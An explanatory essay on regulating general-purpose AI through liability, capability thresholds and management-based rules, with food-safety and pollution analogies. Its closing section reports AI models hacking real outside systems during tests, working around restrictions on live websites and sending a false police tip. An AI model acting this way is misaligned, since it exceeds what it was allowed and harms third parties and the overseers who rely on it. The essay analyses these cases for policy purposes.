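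Coglianese and Crum also object that model cards are full of technical detail that ordinary consumers struggle to understand, so the cards put little pressure on firms to improve. This matters less if the reader is a regulator. Schuett and colleagues think reporting rules can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what information governments should request. They add that firms have reasons to withhold information, such as protecting intellectual property, which makes a vague duty easier to evade.

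### Liability after the harm

Liability does not require regulators to predict what will go wrong. If a diner falls ill after an AI tool gives a wrong answer about nuts, a court can deal with the case even if no regulator knew beforehand whether a fault would arise in the data, design, training or hardware. Coglianese and Crum therefore want liability to be part of any scheme for multifunctional AI. It is particularly useful for harms nobody thought to list.

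But the diner can sue only after falling ill. The prospect of paying damages should make firms more careful, though Coglianese and Crum point out that uncertainty about how a court will rule can weaken this effect.

The diner must also show who caused the harm. The developer may say it never offered allergy advice, and the firm that adapted the model may say it only sold an ordering system. The restaurant may blame both of them, or the diner for not asking a waiter. Coglianese and Crum add the suppliers of training data to the list of possible defendants.

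Courts often ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. Foreseeability is hard for a plaintiff to prove when models can solve tasks in ways that do not match human intuition. Coglianese and Crum do not say so, but the more uses a model has, the more easily its developer can argue that it did not foresee the one that caused harm. Lawmakers could make developers pay regardless of fault, but Coglianese and Crum worry that very strict liability would suppress good uses along with bad ones. It would also do little about a catastrophe whose damages exceeded everything the developer owned.

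### Thresholds for a few severe dangers

Coglianese and Crum suspect that performance standards are infeasible "in many if not most cases". Developers nevertheless test their general models for a few specific dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and set thresholds for them. Schuett and colleagues describe the company policies that govern these tests. The developer names the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, tests for them, and states in advance which safeguards it would add. It also commits to pause development and release if it cannot add them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such policies by mid-2024, and 16 companies promised similar ones at a summit in Seoul that year.

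Tests of this kind avoid much of the difficulty that the variety of uses creates. A tester can check whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen without knowing who will use the model or for what. There are also far fewer dangers this severe than there are uses. A standard that covered only those dangers would be incomplete, but that is no reason to reject it, just as it is no reason to reject brake tests that they do not cover airbags.

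Measurement is the more serious problem. When testers find no dangerous ability in a model, the model may lack it, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Schuett and colleagues call the work of bringing out abilities elicitation, and it includes giving a model tools, better prompts or extra training. Elicitation can greatly change the results, and the developer's own staff are usually best placed to do it. A regulator who prescribed one method could soon be approving models based on an obsolete test.

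Anthropic ran into the measurement problem in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had. The threshold was still useful because doubt was enough to trigger precautions, but Anthropic had set it and made the final judgment itself. A legal standard with fines attached would need firmer measurements, or a rule that counts unresolved doubt against the developer.

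Schuett and colleagues would start with principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks of frontier systems to an acceptable level, and move to specific rules later. The right time to switch depends mainly on how well people understand a risk and whether they know what conduct would reduce it. It also depends on whether the body writing the rule has enough expertise and can update the rule quickly. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues judged that thresholds and evaluations were not ready for specific rules, because the risks were changing fast, no best practices existed, and experts disagreed about which safeguards were adequate. But they also cite a survey of 51 specialists in which 98 percent agreed that leading developers should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities.

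They expect rules to become more specific as practices mature and regulators gain expertise, but they note that rules can also become less specific. US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, which the industry found burdensome and which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s, the regulators relied more on principles.

Coglianese and Crum would not count a duty to keep risk "acceptable" as a performance standard. They argue that a binding principle too vague to measure works much like liability, under which a firm can't be sure it has complied until someone passes judgment. Schuett and colleagues try to have that judgment made earlier. They suggest that, before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

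EU practice is still closer to principles than to specific rules. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, providers write their own safety frameworks. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* was still clarifying how a provider should divide responsibility for severe risks among its people. The new ban in Article 5 is more specific because it names an output that a tester can try to reproduce, but it doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be.

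Coglianese and Crum's doubts are therefore more convincing about standards that regulators write than about thresholds in general. Developers already set thresholds for a few severe dangers. This is close to what Coglianese and Crum expect, since they think the regulator's main challenge will be to make firms set their own "performance standards."

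## Can firms be required to manage the risks themselves?

Management-based regulation requires firms to look for the risks in their own work, plan how to control them, and keep records that an outsider can check. Coglianese and Lazer named the approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), long before Coglianese turned to foundation models. They divide a firm's activity into planning, action and results. Management-based regulation governs the planning, prescriptive rules govern the actions, and performance standards govern the results. They recommend management-based regulation mainly where firms differ too much or change too quickly for one required design to suit them all, and where results are too costly to measure.

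American meat inspection had both problems. Inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results could arrive after the meat had shipped. No single process would suit every plant, because their products ranged from ground beef to meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Each plant lists what could go wrong at every stage, finds the points where it can control a hazard, and sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then monitors those points, corrects failures and records what it did.

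### A plan for a general chatbot

Coglianese and Crum would have AI developers follow a similar cycle, which managers call plan-do-check-act. Suppose a firm is about to release a general chatbot. It first lists what people already use the model for, what else they might do with it, and how each use could go wrong. The list can't be complete, though Coglianese and Crum suggest that developers may be able to use AI to forecast uses. The firm then sets procedures for its engineers, which might include red-teaming, where testers try to make the model misbehave.

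After release, the firm monitors the model and gives users a way to report problems. These reports matter because users, not developers, discovered several notable flaws in language models. When a problem turns up, the firm changes the model or its procedures, warns users and updates the plan.

For example, monitoring might show that many parents ask the chatbot how much medicine to give a child, a use the plan did not mention. The firm would add this use to the plan, have pharmacists check a sample of answers, change the model if the answers were poor, and record all this. No regulator would have needed to foresee the question. A government or private auditor could later ask to see the sample and question why the firm accepted the remaining errors. Coglianese and Crum would also let regulators order an emergency audit if they learned of a dangerous defect.

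Coglianese and Crum also want firms to share information with each other. Their article on leashes points to aviation, where people can anonymously report pilots who seem impaired or dangerous. A central, mandatory system of this kind for AI would help firms and regulators see whether separate incidents have the same technical cause.

### The leash

Coglianese and Crum prefer the image of a leash to that of a guardrail because they want people to keep watching AI tools after release. A leash lets a dog explore, but unlike a guardrail on a mountain road, it protects passers-by only while someone holds it. They leave regulators to decide which tools need a leash, how strong it should be, and what part people should play in holding it.

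To decide which tools' makers should be required to manage the risks, they suggest asking whether a person doing the same task would face regulation. If so, the tool presumably should too. If not, the regulator can ask what the worst outcome would be. A film recommender may lose its company subscribers, whereas a robotic car delivering pizza may hit someone. A general chatbot performs both regulated and trivial tasks, so it would nearly always qualify, and the harder decision would be how strict to make the requirement.

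A regulator can make risk-management requirements stricter by demanding more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results, or its own approval of the firm's plan. Coglianese and Crum would base the strictness on the AI tool's range of tasks, the harm it could do and its past performance. For instance, a developer who uses a training set known to make models leak personal information should face stricter requirements.

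Approving plans in advance takes a regulator a lot of time. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canadian regulators do it for fish processors, while the poorly funded US Food and Drug Administration checks plans afterwards. The duties are also hard to word. An inspector can't easily enforce a duty to have "appropriate" procedures, but a very detailed list would bring back the rigidity of a prescriptive rule.

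Managers and engineers inside the firm monitor and control its AI. Outside experts can also help during training. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may learn to rely on a timestamp in the corner of the image, and data on where radiologists look can redirect it to the chest. But naming a human overseer isn't enough, as the fatal crash in Arizona showed. Coglianese and Crum therefore want regulators or independent auditors to oversee the firms.

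They also accept some fixed rules alongside the leash, such as the crisis hotline rule for chatbots. The developer would still have to look for other ways its chatbot might harm a user at risk. The Department of Agriculture had already combined the two approaches for food by adding limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to its planning rules.

### Evidence from factories and juice

A Massachusetts law requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but it does not require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer report that the state's toxic emissions fell by 87 percent during the 1990s. But emissions also fell by more than the national average in many other New England states without a comparable law, so that figure is weak evidence that planning works.

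Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made a better comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and Bennear used data on just over 31,000 factories across the country to compare changes at the factories these laws covered with changes at the others. The covered factories made larger cuts in the total pounds of chemicals they released and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

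In *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project behind Bennear's study, Stavins and Miller (2004) write that up to 40 percent of the recorded decline in Massachusetts may be an effect of reporting thresholds. Factories had to report a chemical only above a certain threshold, so releases that fell below it disappeared from the data.

The same project produced a model in which management-based rules cost less than the alternatives when firms vary widely, the risk is hard to measure, regulators would otherwise need a great deal of information, and nobody is sure how large the risk is. General AI models meet all four conditions. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80 percent of Massachusetts facilities had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans, though the law did not require it. But a factory that uses less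 of a chemical also buys less of it, so its interest partly matches the public's, while an AI developer that finds a harm in a popular feature may have to give up revenue to fix it. Bennear's result is thus good evidence that compulsory planning can change what firms do, but weaker evidence that AI developers would act on unwelcome findings.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, measured illness directly, using records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change over the same period in a group not covered by it. They found that the rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year linked to products containing juice, and that its benefits compared favorably with its cost.

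The rule they studied, the FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001), requires processors to plan, but it also sets a performance standard. They must treat juice to reduce the most resistant relevant germ by a factor of 100,000. The study therefore supports combining planning with fixed targets, but it can't show how much the planning contributed. Juice makers also knew which germs to look for, because microbiologists can identify the ones that make people ill and count them in a sample. Developers have no such test for most harms from a chatbot.

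### Paper plans and hidden hazards

Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may merely "go through the motions", complying on paper while changing little, and their answer is auditing. The early years of HACCP show how demanding auditing is. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had not completed their hazard analysis, according to Coglianese and Lazer. The department had inspectors in every plant all the time who could check whether a plant followed its plan, but most lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good.

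*Salmonella* nevertheless fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, after the department introduced HACCP. That before-and-after comparison does not rule out other causes, but it suggests that a badly run planning rule may still do some good. AI auditors would need at least as much expertise, and regulators have trouble hiring people with AI skills. Private auditors could supply some of that expertise, though an auditor paid by the firm it audits has a reason to be lenient.

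A harder problem is that a firm may prefer not to know about the hazards. In Coglianese and Lazer's simple model, *C* is the cost of studying the hazards and *M* is what the firm gains or loses by acting on the results. Without a law, the firm does the study only if the expected value of *M* exceeds *C*, and it acts only if *M* turns out to be positive.

Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study will uncover a change worth $1 million to it, and no benefit otherwise. The study is worth up to $100,000 to the firm. If the regulator promises to enforce whatever the firm's studies recommend, the firm also sees a 10 percent chance that it will have to spend $2 million on something that benefits only the public. The study's expected value drops to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not do it. A duty to act on findings can therefore discourage firms from doing studies. Coglianese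 and Lazer conclude that when neither the study nor acting on it pays for itself, which they think is probably the most common case, the law must penalize firms both for failing to plan and for failing to carry out the plan.

A firm required to manage its own risks can still leave out a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot and that would be expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer admit that these are often the hazards for which regulators most need the firm's knowledge. Coglianese and Crum say that firms are better placed than regulators to understand their tools, "assuming they have the right incentives". They would give auditors access to technical records, including information about training. Access helps only if the firm has recorded the hazard, so the law would probably also need to protect employees who report what the records omit.

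### Harms that nobody foresees

Howell (2024) objects to the whole approach in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Howell distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A firm that manages risk knows the possible outcomes and tries to make the bad ones less likely. Howell argues that nobody understands the behavior of generative AI models, or of the people and institutions using them, well enough to list the possible outcomes. In Howell's view, no plan can prevent a harm that nobody could have known about, and some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell would write rules for specific uses and rely on redress for harm, particularly insurance.

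Coglianese and Crum agree that nobody can foresee every use. They do not address Howell, but the later steps of their cycle are a partial reply, because monitoring can catch an unforeseen harm while it is still small. Monitoring and compensation both come too late if the first sign of a problem is a catastrophe.

Insurers evidently find this uncertainty difficult too, and insurance has become harder to rely on. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

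### Planning duties in current law

Coglianese and Crum see management-based rules emerging in early AI policy. President Trump rescinded one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The main remaining duties are in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
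| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Applies since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
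| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical safety incidents | In effect since January 2026 |

Coglianese and Crum describe Article 9 as the provision most like a leash. It requires a "continuous iterative process" and covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. But a provider has to start from a system's intended purpose, and that approach suits a hiring tool better than a general chatbot.

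Article 55 applies to the general models themselves. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Signatories write a safety framework, assess each model before release, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. SB 53 also requires large developers to write and follow a framework, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not require the independent audits that Coglianese and Crum consider necessary.

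Both regimes are narrower than the plan Coglianese and Crum describe. The code focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could meet these duties without studying how parents use its chatbot to work out a child's dose of medicine.

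Another difficulty with the EU's rule on reporting incidents is that Article 55 makes the provider of a *model* report serious incidents, but the Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI *system*. They must lead, directly or indirectly, to certain harms, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. If a restaurant's ordering system gives a diner wrong advice about nuts, the model's developer may never hear of it, because the system belongs to the restaurant. Even if the developer does, someone must decide whether the model or the restaurant's software caused the error. The definition could also miss the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because a thief could copy them without any system malfunctioning or anyone yet coming to harm. The code fills part of this gap by setting a reporting deadline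 for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights.

### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give some indication of how well a leading developer monitors its own models. Treating them as a test of management-based regulation is an inference, not a claim by Coglianese and Crum, who wrote before the incidents happened.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. News outlets reported similar incidents with models from Meta (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*,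 August 2026) and Google (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

Anthropic then disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

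The cycle worked in some respects. Anthropic investigated, published its findings and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. But the harm arose during testing, which is supposed to reveal dangers before they reach the public, so a developer's plan has to cover the risks of its own tests. The delay is more worrying, because the police had no reason to suspect that the tip came from an AI company's test. Only Anthropic was likely to notice, and a more damaging message could have misled an investigation for weeks.

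The reporting duties would probably not have helped. A tip that ended up as spam did not cause the kinds of harm that either the EU or California requires developers to report. Even for a reportable incident, the deadlines in the EU code and SB 53 start only when the developer becomes aware of it, so a developer that monitors poorly gets more time.

A count of published incidents would not show which developer is safest either, since a developer that looks harder will find more. Environmental regulators have a similar problem. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring may raise or lower the pollution that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. An auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could have checked how often anyone reviewed what the models did online. Coglianese and Crum would tighten the leash on a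 tool with a poor record, which in this case could mean setting a fixed deadline for reviewing the logs of any test with access to the live internet.
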